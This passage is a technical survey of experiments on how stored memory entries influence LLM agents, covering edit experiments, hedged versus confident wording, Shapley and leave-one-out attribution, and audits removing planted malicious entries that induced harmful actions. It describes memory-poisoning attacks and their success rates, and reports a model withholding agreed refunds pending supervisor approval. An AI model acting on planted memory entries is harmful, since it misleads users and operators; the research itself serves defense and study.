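Xu and colleagues did not validate these verdicts against human judgement. Their software checks only that the judge has read the required evidence. For example, before rating an entry as unused, the judge must read every step in which the agent could have used it. The judge rated entries in 15,271 groups, and the software sent back its answers for 949 of them. In 627 of these, the judge had rated an entry as having little or no influence before reading all the relevant steps. It rarely changed its ratings after further reading. This shows that the judge was consistent, but its ratings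 could still be wrong.

Under the rules, the judge probably misses some of the memory's influence. It counts routine actions, such as running tests, only if a specific detail links them to the entry, so it can rarely credit general advice. Nearly half of TencentDB's relevant entries were copies of one block of general working principles. The agent received this block in 1,996 runs, and the judge credited it with an action in 9 of them. The principles may have had no effect, or they may have made the agent slightly more careful throughout, which no single action would reveal.

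The judge can also credit an entry for something the model would have done anyway, as in the download example. The log alone is not enough to correct either error. Xu and colleagues did not rerun tasks with single entries removed, and they do not claim a counterfactual effect.

For 51.8% of the entries in the records that the agent acted on, the first such action came after the step at which the entry arrived. For 11%, it came at least five steps later. An edit experiment that measured only the next action would have missed about half of these uses.

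### Correct values that agents did not act on

Mishra and Mishra checked for use more mechanically. Their software searches the agent's tool calls for the exact values that a task requires, such as a refund amount. The ignore rate covers only episodes in which the delivered text contained all of those values:

ignore rate = 1 − (episodes in which the tool calls contained every value) / (episodes in which the delivered text contained every value)

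With GPT-4.1 mini and a memory that retrieves entries by similarity, the measured rate of non-use was 1 − 30/55, or 0.45. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.32 and 0.59. The measured rate is also likely to be an overestimate. A person labelled 100 episodes without seeing the software's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 93. In the other seven, the person found that the agent had used the value, often in a different format, and the software had missed it.

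The 55 episodes come from tasks in which a fact changes between sessions. A customer first agrees to one refund amount and later to another, and the agent must pay the newer one. The success rates imply about 60 such episodes in total, so retrieval missed the correct value in only about five. In most failures, the agent had the right amount in its input.

Agents often had both the old amount and the new one, and the entries had no dates to show which was newer. Mishra and Mishra found that agents sometimes averaged the two values, asked the user which was right, or chose the old one. On the same tasks, agents whose memory was a summary rewritten after every session succeeded in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the subject area, compared with 35% to 70% for agents using similarity retrieval. This suggests that the main problem was the contradiction between the entries, not a general failure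 to read them.

Li and colleagues found similar errors in question answering. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned at length. On 38% of them, the version without such reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents.

Newer models may instead leave a value unused because the evidence for it is weak. Given the full transcripts of earlier sessions, the three models in Mishra and Mishra's main experiment completed every changed-refund task, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75%. Its records show that it quoted the agreed amounts but declined to pay them and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the amounts was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had claimed. The software would count such an episode as ignoring memory, although the agent had read the entry and reasoned about it. Claude Sonnet 5 completed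 all of these tasks, so not all recent models are this cautious.

### Four cases that look alike

Suppose an investigator deletes the `--serial` note and the agent's test command stays the same. The agent may never have received the note, or may have received it but overlooked it. It may also have read the note but had the same information from another source, or read it and decided not to follow it. Further edits and the right logs can distinguish these cases.

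| Case | What to look for in the log | Edit that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrieved | The note's text is missing from every model input | Put the note directly into the input |
| Delivered but overlooked | The note is in the input, and the agent neither mentions it nor uses its content | Move the note next to the user's request |
| Read but redundant | The agent saw the flag elsewhere or planned to use it before the note arrived | Change the flag in the note, then remove the other sources |
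| Read but rejected | The agent mentions the note and gives a reason for not following it | Change the reason for the rejection and keep the advice |

The log has to contain the model's actual input, because a list of search results does not show which entries were clipped. Search can also miss an entry because it is long. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites evidence that the models used for similarity search do worse when the relevant content comes late in a text, so a long record that mentions `--serial` only in its last line might rank low. If the agent uses the flag once the investigator puts the record into its input, retrieval was the problem.

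To test whether an agent overlooked a note, an investigator can add a copy at the end of the context, as Zhang and colleagues did with a problem. At 8,000 tokens, the added copy brought all nine models to within 4 points of their scores with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, it worked fully for only two of the four models tested. Adding a copy changes the text's position, repetition and prominence together. Moving the note instead avoids the repetition, but a note beside the request may look like part of the user's instructions. The investigator can check for this by moving an irrelevant note to the same place.

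To test a note that repeats information available elsewhere, the investigator can replace the real flag in it, `--serial`, with an invented one, `--one-by-one`. If the agent types the invented flag, deleting the note had no effect only because the agent could get the real flag elsewhere. If it keeps using `--serial`, it either overlooked the note or trusted another source more. The investigator can then delete both the note and the README's mention of the flag. An agent that still uses `--serial` must have another source, such as the database settings or its weights. Other notes with the same advice can also supply the flag, so the investigator has to delete entries in groups to rule them out.

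Deleting a note is particularly misleading when the agent has read the note and declined to act on it. When Claude Opus 4.8 refused to pay a refund, deleting the agreed amount would not have changed the outcome, because the model could not have paid without knowing the amount. The investigator could instead add a record that a supervisor had approved the refund. If the agent then pays, the missing approval was the obstacle. This test is useful because the agent's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one. A control run should add a supervisor's message of similar length about something else, in case any mention of a supervisor makes the model more likely to pay.

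### Why a failed retrieval benchmark does not rule out influence

A model that scores poorly on tests of finding text in long inputs may still have followed a particular note. The score is an average over many passages and questions. Whether the model uses one note depends on the note's wording, its position and the text around it. An agent may also have many chances to use a note. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the entries that Mem0 retrieved at the start of a task stayed in the input until the end.

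Even a very low average doesn't show that the passages had no effect. In the 2023 results, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the answer in tenth place than with no passages. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer passage, because it removes the 19 distractors too. The counterfactual comparison removes only the answer passage and keeps the other 19. If the model would score 40% with the distractors alone, then adding the answer passage would have raised its score by almost 14 points, even though the total stayed below the score with no passages.

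These benchmarks also measure whether a model returns the text it needs, but text it doesn't need can influence it too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, when the problem to be solved was in the middle of the input, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to another problem in the input, compared with 22% when it came last. Some answers are small numbers that match by chance, but the difference suggests that nearby text often determined the wrong answer. Similarly, an agent that overlooks the `--serial` note may be following an outdated note beside it.

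## When small edits to memory change behaviour

Switching between Xu and colleagues' four memory configurations barely changed how many bugs a coding agent fixed. In other experiments, much smaller edits to stored text affected behaviour far more. Altering one letter in an inherited memory changed which record most agents chose to check, and adding the word "probably" to a false note stopped some agents from acting on it. In the clearest cases, the edited text was the agent's main or only basis for the decision being measured.

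### Agents that repeat their past work

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. Each memory entry is a raw record of an earlier task and the agent's output. For each new task, the system retrieves one to four similar entries and shows them to the model as examples.

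The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a code plagiarism detector.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the agents copied their memories. Similar questions have similar answers, so an agent without memory would also write similar code. The published curves also plot running averages over the whole sequence of tasks. As the store grows, retrieval finds closer matches, and both averages can rise together even if the agent ignores the retrieved memories.

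Editing the text that the agent retrieves gives better evidence. For AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored outputs with the correct driving paths. Performance improved immediately, and the gap widened over time when the agent stored everything it did or everything that a language model approved. In a separate test, they added random errors to the initial driving paths, and performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

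When an agent also saves its output, a copied mistake can become an example for the next task. Xiong and colleagues call this "error propagation". Wang and colleagues use "error reproduction" only for their loop, in which an old error enters a new rule. The table shows how much the storage rule mattered over 2,392 hospital tasks, 2,000 driving tasks and 1,200 network tasks.

| What the agent added to memory | EHRAgent, % correct | AgentDriver, % successful | CIC-IoT Agent, % correct |
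|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

EHRAgent was three times as accurate with about 1,000 checked memory entries as with 2,400 unchecked ones. The check stands in for a human reviewer, so part of the gain comes from information that an agent working alone wouldn't have. For CIC-IoT Agent, the first three rules gave almost the same result.

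Deleting entries from memory could raise or lower accuracy. One rule removed an entry once the system had retrieved it several times and the resulting outputs had been poor on average. When outputs were judged against known answers, the rule raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and CIC-IoT Agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the outputs instead, the rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Some of the deleted entries had not led to similar outputs even on similar tasks. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues describe such entries as work that seems correct but is of little use as an example, or even misleading. The rule removed many entries at once, so the results don't show the effect of deleting any single one.

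*Beyond Self-Reflection* reports an experiment that removed one lesson at a time from an agent's memory in retail customer-service tasks. The agent had retrieved each lesson for the task, and people had confirmed that it was wrong. Removing the lesson, without letting another entry take its place, cut the share of runs with the associated error from 50% to 30% and raised task success from 40% to 55%. If the 60 runs per condition are treated as independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time for the error and 10% for success. The lesson was not the only cause of the error, since the model sometimes made the same mistake without it. But the result shows that a condensed lesson can affect behaviour, even though Zhao and colleagues found weak average effects.

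Wrong facts can spread in the same way. *MemDoctor* (2026) compares inserted errors with control edits in the memory of agents that handle images and text. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 points over the control, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the altered record. The experiment covered only 20 scenes and one model. How long an error lasts depends on the model and the kind of fact. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors about a user's preferences lasted longest with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and errors about plans lasted longest with OLMo3-7B-Instruct.

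### One letter in an inherited memory

*Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* tests much smaller edits. An agent inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions and has to respond to declining business figures. It can offer a promotional discount or simplify the process for new users. Before acting, it may request the full archived record behind one of the six memories.

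The one-line version of memory_73 describes an earlier discount favourably, but according to the full record, the discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. The experiment counts how often the agent requests the full record first, so an effect of 78 points means that the share of runs in which it did so changed by 78 percentage points. The effect does not measure how often the agent made a good decision.

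One edit changed a single letter in a field called ACTIVE_PLAN_ID, which selected which of two plans was active. Every prompt described both plans. Agents requested the target record in 88.0% of runs when the letter selected the discount plan and in 10.0% when it selected the other, a difference of 78.0 points (95% interval 74.3 to 81.7). The difference ranged from 34 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96 for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Assigning the plan in a full sentence had an only slightly larger effect, 84.0 points.

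The first analysis put the effect at only 7.3 points because it compared the letters instead of the plans they stood for. The experiment had swapped the letters between the plans in half of the runs to keep a preference for one letter from biasing the result, so the effects largely cancelled out when compared by letter. A rerun of 1,200 episodes, with the corrected calculation registered in advance, gave 89.0% and 7.3%, a difference of 81.7 points.

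Other edits told the agent which record to check first. One version gave only the identifier "memory_73", and another of the same length gave the criterion "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take". Across six models, agents requested the target record in 1.7% of runs with no instruction, 56.2% with the identifier and 91.2% with the criterion. Claude Opus 5 requested it in 0 of 40 runs with the identifier and in all 40 with the criterion, while the three GPT-5.6 models followed both. In nine other models, the difference was much smaller (76.1% with the identifier and 83.3% with the criterion), and its interval extended to zero.

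Giving both forms together undid the effect on Opus 5. When "(memory_73)" followed the criterion, the model requested the target in 3 of 40 runs, compared with all 40 when "(as stated)" followed it instead. On Claude Fable 5, either addition almost eliminated the requests. Adding "(set by the operator; follow it)" after the combined form raised Opus 5's request rate by 96 points.

This might suggest that Opus 5 distrusts unexplained instructions in inherited notes, but *Plan Pointers* explicitly makes no claim about the mechanism. It lists four possible explanations that its design can't separate: a trained disposition, a preference for reasons over identifiers, the extra length, and the way the store presents the field. The results also depend on exact wording. Changing the end of the criterion to "a direction that is not currently in your plan" cut Opus 5's requests from 40 of 40 to 7 of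 40, but Fable 5 followed the new version every time.

A further study continued the runs until the model made a decision. In one version of the task, the archived record had been withdrawn, so the discount was the choice consistent with the current record. Compared with no instruction, the criterion raised the share of runs choosing the discount by 100 percentage points for Opus 5 and lowered it by 32 for Fable 5.1, with 25 runs per condition. Fable 5.1 also requested the target in fewer runs with the criterion, 2 instead of 12. In an earlier study, however, the same criterion had slightly increased this model's requests, from 13 to 17 of 40, so the direction of the effect is not stable. The paper doesn't claim that the change in requests caused the change in decisions.

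### The same claim with and without doubt

An agent's behaviour can also change when summarising a memory removes a word such as "probably". Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an agent that grants, denies or escalates requests for access. A fictional employee, Alice, has viewer clearance, the lowest level, but the agent's memory describes her as an administrator. Kwon changed the wording of this claim and measured the share of 72 decisions in which the agent granted access it should have refused.

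| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, falsely attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
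| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the flat statement, the models granted every request that an administrator could have been granted. The repeated 81% therefore reflects the mix of requests, not five independent measurements of how much the models rely on memory.

Kwon reversed the situation, so that Alice was really an administrator but the memory listed her as a viewer, without hedging. The three models tested wrongly denied every request, so the agents were not simply inclined to grant access. When the memory included the word "probably", Sonnet 4.6 and Llama escalated the requests instead, but GPT-4o-mini still denied them.

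Not every expression of doubt worked. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like "Alice is an admin". GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, acted on such hearsay in only 5% of decisions, so newer models may be less vulnerable.

Memory systems often remove the doubt themselves. Mem0 and LangMem, a similar system, rewrote a casual remark about Alice's promotion as a definite statement in all five phrasings tested. A store that kept the conversation word for word preserved the doubt. Each of the four extraction models tested in Mem0 removed it from at least four of the five phrasings. When Kwon instructed the extractor to preserve the speaker's uncertainty, wrongful grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent could still act on statements that were originally confident.

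Labelling a memory as unverified can make an agent too cautious when the memory is correct. When Alice's true clearance was in memory with such a label, Haiku 4.5 unnecessarily escalated 74% of decisions and Qwen escalated none. The experiments used constructed cases in which memory was usually the only evidence about Alice's clearance.

Kwon's result also matters for designing other edits. A paraphrase that drops "probably" can reverse an agent's decision, even if the change seems harmless. Paraphrases used as controls therefore have to keep the stated confidence the same.

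### Too much influence, or too little

A single memory entry often contains several facts that should influence the answer to different degrees. *MEMCALIB* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits entries into separate propositions and gives each a target level of influence for the current question. "Ignore" means the proposition should not affect the answer, "bound" that it should provide limited support, and "control" that it should determine an important part of the answer. In the discount task, the shop agent should ignore a note about product photos, while the `--serial` note should control the test command.

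A language model reads each answer and judges how much it used each proposition. With the levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, the totals for an answer are

over-use = Σ max(actual level − target level, 0)

under-use = Σ max(target level − actual level, 0)

The two sums are separate, so relying too heavily on one fact can't make up for neglecting another.

On 1,500 test questions about health, coding and general matters, GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall, but it used every proposition at the target level in only 28% of answers. It over-used at least one in 53% and under-used at least one in 36%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B over-used memory in 80% of answers and under-used it in 31%. The smaller Qwen3-8B under-used memory more often (62%) than it over-used it (50%). These rates depend partly on how many propositions an answer has to handle, because each one is another chance for an error.

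A human annotator agreed with the judge on 96.7% of 150 sampled verdicts. But this judge, like Xu and colleagues', cannot establish that a memory caused what the model wrote. Language models also set the target levels, so some apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about how much a fact should matter.

Cao and colleagues do use counterfactual edits to train models. They take an answer, remove a group of propositions from the memory M to get M′, and calculate how this changes the probability of each token yₜ, given the question x and the earlier tokens:

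dₜ = log p(yₜ | x, M, earlier tokens) − log p(yₜ | x, M′, earlier tokens)

A positive value means the removed propositions made the token more likely. This method can locate the words that depend on a memory without rerunning the agent many times, but it doesn't show what the agent would have written instead.

An entry's influence also depends on its role in answering a question. In *Memory Makes the Difference*, a study by Dartmouth College and Microsoft, Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) sort entries into five types. Answer entries contain the required information, clarifying entries identify the person or event in question, and enriching entries add useful detail. Distracting entries seem relevant but mislead, and irrelevant entries are unrelated to the question. If the question is about a manager's advice, an answer entry might contain the advice and a clarifying entry might identify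 the manager.

The researchers gave GPT-4o only the answer entries, then added other types. They scored each change with an improvement rate:

improvement rate = (answers that got better) / (answers whose score changed)

Adding clarifying entries produced accuracy improvement rates of 0.60 and 1.00 on two collections of long conversations, while adding distracting entries produced rates of 0.42 and 0.50. When the researchers replaced the answer entries with all the other types, the rates were only 0.05 and 0.10, so almost every change lowered accuracy.

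These rates don't measure the size of the effect, because they leave out every answer whose score stayed the same. A rate of 1.00 could come from a handful of questions, and clarifying entries were scarce. Retrieval might return only one clarifying entry but more than ten irrelevant ones, so the conditions being compared also differ in length. The labels are not entirely reliable either. Distracting entries are supposed to mislead, but compared with no memory, they alone gave improvement rates for accuracy of 0.86 and 0.75. Some of them probably contained useful information.

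### Why some edits matter more than others

Of the conditions for large effects, the agent's lack of another source has the clearest experimental support. Kwon gave three models an official directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer, while their memory still called her an administrator. The models wrongly granted none of the 30 requests and did not need to escalate any. They had an instruction to distrust and check the memory, but Kwon reports that they also relied on the directory when the memory was a flat statement with no such instruction. *MemDoctor* likewise reports that an error's impact depends on whether other evidence is available.

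This fits the small effects in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the agent could read the code itself and solved most tasks without memory. But Kwon's test, where the directory contradicted the memory, shows only that an agent can follow a better source over a memory entry. It doesn't test whether a note matters less when the README repeats it. Testing that would require deleting the `--serial` note both with and without the flag in the README.

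More direct instructions did not always have more influence. The identifier was the most direct instruction in *Plan Pointers*, yet Opus 5 never followed it in the main comparison. Kwon's flat statement determined every decision for which clearance mattered, although it was not an instruction. Neither experiment compared an ordinary lesson from past work with the same lesson written as a command, so whether a lesson reads like an instruction may still help explain why some lessons had a weak effect.

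Closeness to the present task is harder to assess, because it can mean that two tasks look similar or that a stored memory still applies. Xiong and colleagues measured how similar tasks look, and observed only a correlation between similarity and copying. *MemHarness* (2026) instead makes a small change to the current situation so that a stored memory no longer applies. In one example, the memory is advice to buy a product after selecting all its options. The agent follows this advice at first, but rejects it when the edited price exceeds the user's $50 limit. *Experience Rot* (2026) also keeps the agent's experience fixed and changes the environment, to measure whether the agent checks for changes before reusing what it did earlier. Both designs test whether an agent notices that a memory no longer applies, but neither varies how similar the tasks look while keeping the memory equally applicable,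 which would be necessary to show that similarity causes copying.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of specificity. Kwon's "is" and "is probably" sentences name the same person and the same clearance, so specificity can't explain their different effects. With Opus 5, the more specific identifier had less influence than the criterion. Vague lessons may still be weak because they don't tell the agent what to do. A direct test would compare "run the tests with `--serial`" with equally long but vaguer advice to run tests carefully, in the same position and on the same tasks.

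Effects differ in size partly because the researchers measured different things. In the study that continued to a decision, Opus 5 requested the target record in 1 of 25 runs with the identifier in the instruction and in all 25 with the criterion. But when the record was still valid, it made the choice consistent with the record in all 25 runs under each instruction, and also with no instruction. The change in wording therefore shifted the request rate by 96 percentage points but had no effect on this decision. Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues mostly measured overall task success, whereas the largest effects in the memory-editing experiments were on the specific choice that the edited text was about.

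## How to find which entry was responsible

Agents usually receive several entries at once, so an investigator who finds that memory affected a decision still has to work out which entry was responsible. Deleting entries one at a time can make them all seem irrelevant, because if two give the same advice, the agent still has one when the other is deleted. Giving the agent only one entry at a time avoids this problem but misses entries that affect the decision only in combination.

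### Three measures and two cases

Let v(S) be the outcome when the agent receives the set of entries S and everything else stays the same. The outcome might be the success rate or the share of runs that use `--serial`. With N for the full set of entries, the two simplest measures for an entry i are

leave-one-out effect = v(N) − v(N without i)

add-one effect = v(i alone) − v(none)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. The calculation starts from an empty memory, adds the entries one at a time, and records how much the outcome changes when entry i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. For n entries, that is

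φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that excludes i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i.

Suppose the shop's agent receives the `--serial` note (A) and a weekly summary that includes the same flag (B). The agent uses the flag if it has either one. In another repository, note A lists `--profile` as an option the tests need, and note B gives the profile's name, `night`. The agent can type `--profile night` only if it has both notes.

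| | Either entry is enough | Both entries are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(A) and v(B) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| v(AB) | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Add-one effects | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

When either entry is enough, A changes the outcome by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, which averages to ½. When both are needed, A changes the outcome by 0 if added first and by 1 if added second, so the average is still ½. Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(none), so they divide the total effect of memory without counting any of it twice, whereas the leave-one-out effects add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

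Each of the two `--serial` entries has a leave-one-out effect of 0, so a developer can delete either one without changing the agent's behaviour. Deleting both could still change it, because each effect was measured with the other entry in place.

### Telling the two cases apart

The last row of the table comes from

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either entry is enough and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are needed. A negative value means that the entries have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, usually because they supply the same information. With two entries, the interaction equals the leave-one-out effect minus the add-one effect, and the Shapley value is the average of those two effects. Reporting both effects therefore shows the interaction, which the Shapley value alone does not.

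Behnam uses a general version of this decomposition. Each group of entries has a "dividend", which is the part of the outcome that the group produces together and that no smaller group within it produces. The Shapley value gives each member of a group an equal share of that group's dividend. In the first case, A and B each have a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −1, so A receives 1 − ½ = ½. In the second, only the pair has a dividend, and A receives half of it.

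When more than two notes interact, a thorough test needs to start from both the full memory and an empty one. If three notes contain the same flag, deleting any two from the full memory changes nothing, so the comparison shows no interaction. Adding any two to an empty memory, however, shows an interaction of −1. If the agent needs all three notes together, adding any two to an empty memory has no effect, and the interaction appears only when the investigator removes pairs from the full memory.

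Duplicate entries also split the Shapley value between them. If five entries contain the same harmful instruction and any one of them is enough to cause the behaviour, each has a value of 0.2. A rule that deletes every entry above 0.25 would leave all five in memory.

### How many replays each measure needs

An investigator has to run the agent separately for each set of entries. The table shows the number of different sets.

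| Measure | Sets to test | 5 entries | 20 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 6 | 21 |
| Add-one | n + 1 | 6 | 21 |
| Interactions of all pairs, from an empty memory | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 16 | 211 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,048,576 |

Repeating the runs multiplies all of these figures, so measuring the leave-one-out effects of 20 entries with five runs of each set would take 105 replays. An interaction combines four rates, so if each rate has a standard error of 5 points, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points.

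With five delivered entries, an investigator can test all 32 sets. With 20, it is more practical to sample some of the possible orders of adding the entries. Each order passes through 19 sets besides the empty and full ones, so 50 random orders need at most 952 sets. The resulting Shapley values are estimates, so entries with similar values may be ranked incorrectly.

### Random subsets and regression

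Sampling can be much cheaper if only a few entries matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to find which sentences in a model's input led to its answer. They keep the original answer fixed and delete a random subset of the sentences, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go. They then calculate the probability p that the model would give the same answer, and repeat this with other subsets. Finally, they fit

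log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds, has no upper or lower limit, which suits a sum of effects better than a probability does.

In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the input had 98 sentences and 32 random subsets were enough. Ordinary regression could not determine 99 unknowns from 32 results, so the method uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be the case in summaries and question answering. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

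The formula has no term for interactions, so its weights don't distinguish redundant entries from jointly needed ones. Suppose p is 0.9 if the model has at least one of entries A and B, and 0.1 if it has neither. An ordinary regression on the four possible subsets gives each entry a weight of 2.2. The weights are the same if p is 0.9 only when the model has both entries and 0.1 otherwise. Adding a term for the pair would separate the cases, with a weight of −4.4 in the first and +4.4 in the second, but 98 sentences have 4,753 possible pairs.

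The interaction also depends on the choice of scale. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and each of two entries independently multiplies them by nine, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with one entry and to 0.988 with both. The interaction is −0.31 when measured in probabilities, which looks like redundancy, but zero when measured in log odds. The apparent redundancy arises only because probabilities can't rise above 1.

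Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish a source that causes a statement from one that supports it. If the shop's agent misreads a note and reports that the tests passed, the note causes the false report but doesn't support it. Deleting the note could reveal this, but a search for supporting text would miss it. *ContextCite* measures how likely a fixed answer is, which takes one pass through the model for each subset. But testing an agent that acts in many steps would take a full replay for each subset, unless the investigator measures only one decision from a saved context.

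Later methods have applied subset sampling to agents' memory. In *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026), the memory contains rules derived from training problems. For each problem, the method draws several subsets of the relevant rules, runs the model once with each subset, and uses the successes and failures to estimate each rule's Shapley contribution. Because a single run per subset is a noisy measurement, the method has to add up these contributions over many problems. Retrieval then favours rules with high totals.

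*MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates Shapley values for single sentences from past conversations. It groups subsets of these sentences by size and samples from each group, with a budget of 20 to 100 samples per sentence. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B by default, answers using each sampled subset, and another model scores the answers. *MemLens* subtracts the score obtained without any memory, so v(none) is 0. It then keeps the sentences whose values exceed a user-chosen threshold.

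Such a threshold is risky when memories repeat each other. Two sentences that contain the same essential fact would each get half the credit, and the system could delete both. Credit calculated with the small model can also be misleading, because a sentence that helps the small model may be unnecessary for the larger model that does the actual task. Wei and colleagues state that their system improves the balance between answer quality, speed and length on a set of simulated study sessions, but this doesn't show whether the credit given to individual sentences is accurate.

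### Deleting entries after a harmful action

In MemAudit, Tan and colleagues use leave-one-out replays to find planted entries that made an agent act harmfully. For each harmful event, the auditor removes one retrieved entry from the store, runs retrieval and the agent again, and calculates

influence of mᵢ = h(q, y) − h(q, y without mᵢ)

Here q is the request, y is the output, and h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. An entry scores 1 if the harm disappears without it. The auditor adds up each entry's scores over all harmful events.

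MemAudit also gives each entry a second score, for consistency. It finds other entries on similar subjects and uses a language-inference model to estimate how strongly they contradict the entry, with stronger contradiction giving a higher score. It then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.6 on replay and 0.4 on consistency, and removes the highest-ranked entries together. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with GPT-4o after this removal. Planted entries made up 20% of the store for question answering and 15% for the shopping agent.

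| Basis for removing entries | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 70% | 83.3% |
| Random choice | 74% | 87.3% |
| Replay score alone | 32% | 48.3% |
| Consistency score alone | 46% | 47.2% |
| Both scores | 0% | 0% |

Replay found some of the responsible entries, since random deletion did not help. But a third of the attacks on question answering still succeeded. If two planted entries can each cause the harm, removing either one leaves the output harmful, and both get a replay score of 0. The consistency score can break such ties because it doesn't depend on the replay.

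However, the 0% attack success rate depends heavily on the weight given to replay. Attacks on question answering succeeded 34% of the time when the weight was 0.4 instead of 0.6, and 29% of the time when it was 0.8. If Tan and colleagues chose the weight using the same tasks, 0% is probably too optimistic for a new store.

After the audit, attacks on GPT-4o's question answering succeeded 60% of the time when planted entries made up 25% of the store, and 90% of the time when they made up 50%. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the remaining bad entries supporting one another, so that removing one had little effect on the output and they no longer looked inconsistent. This matches the case in which either entry is enough, and both scores fail in it. They did not test the explanation separately, for instance by deleting the planted entries in groups. The paper also lists the same 70% success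 rate before the audit for every level of contamination, including zero, so the figures don't show how much the audit helped at 25%.

The results for DeepSeek are inconsistent. With 20% of the store planted, the main results and both tests of the scoring method give an attack success rate of 10% after the audit, but the comparison of contamination levels gives 0%. Every rate in that comparison is a multiple of 10%, so it may have used only ten questions, in which case the discrepancy is one question.

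An auditor could extend this method by deleting entries in groups. The question-answering agent retrieves five entries, so the auditor could test all 32 subsets for a single event. For longer lists, the auditor could remove half of the entries, check whether the harm persists, and narrow down the group. Each search finds one set of bad entries that is sufficient to cause the harm, so the auditor would have to delete that set and search again until the harm stops.

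### Adding one entry to an empty memory

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses the add-one effect to choose which entries an agent should receive. The method, Causal Memory Intervention, has the model answer a question under three conditions: without memory, with one candidate entry, and with an altered version of that entry. A scorer compares each answer with the correct one, and the method calculates

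utility = (score with the entry) − (score without memory)

stability = (score with the entry) − (score with the altered entry)

It selects an entry if the utility is above 0 and the stability is at least 0.

Srivastava tested this on 87 questions about long conversations, with 89 useful entries, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 harmful ones that were plausible but misleading. The final scores run from 0 to 1.

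| Method | Answer score | Rate of selecting harmful entries | Average entries selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Memory Intervention | 0.846 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Similarity search | 0.839 | 0.609 | 3.0 |
| No memory | 0.429 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark labels each entry as useful, irrelevant or harmful, and the method used these labels to suppress harmful entries before the final selection. The zero for harmful entries is therefore weak evidence, since it doesn't show how many the add-one comparison would have rejected by itself. Srivastava acknowledges that the method used the labels and writes that a deployed version would have to predict them.

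The harmful entries also did little harm. The selection rate counts questions without any harmful entry as 0, so it cannot exceed 54/87, or 0.621. Similarity search's rate of 0.609 means that it selected 53 of the 54 harmful entries, yet its answers scored only 0.007 lower. On average, a harmful entry on its own lowered the score by 0.033, while a useful one raised it by 0.307.

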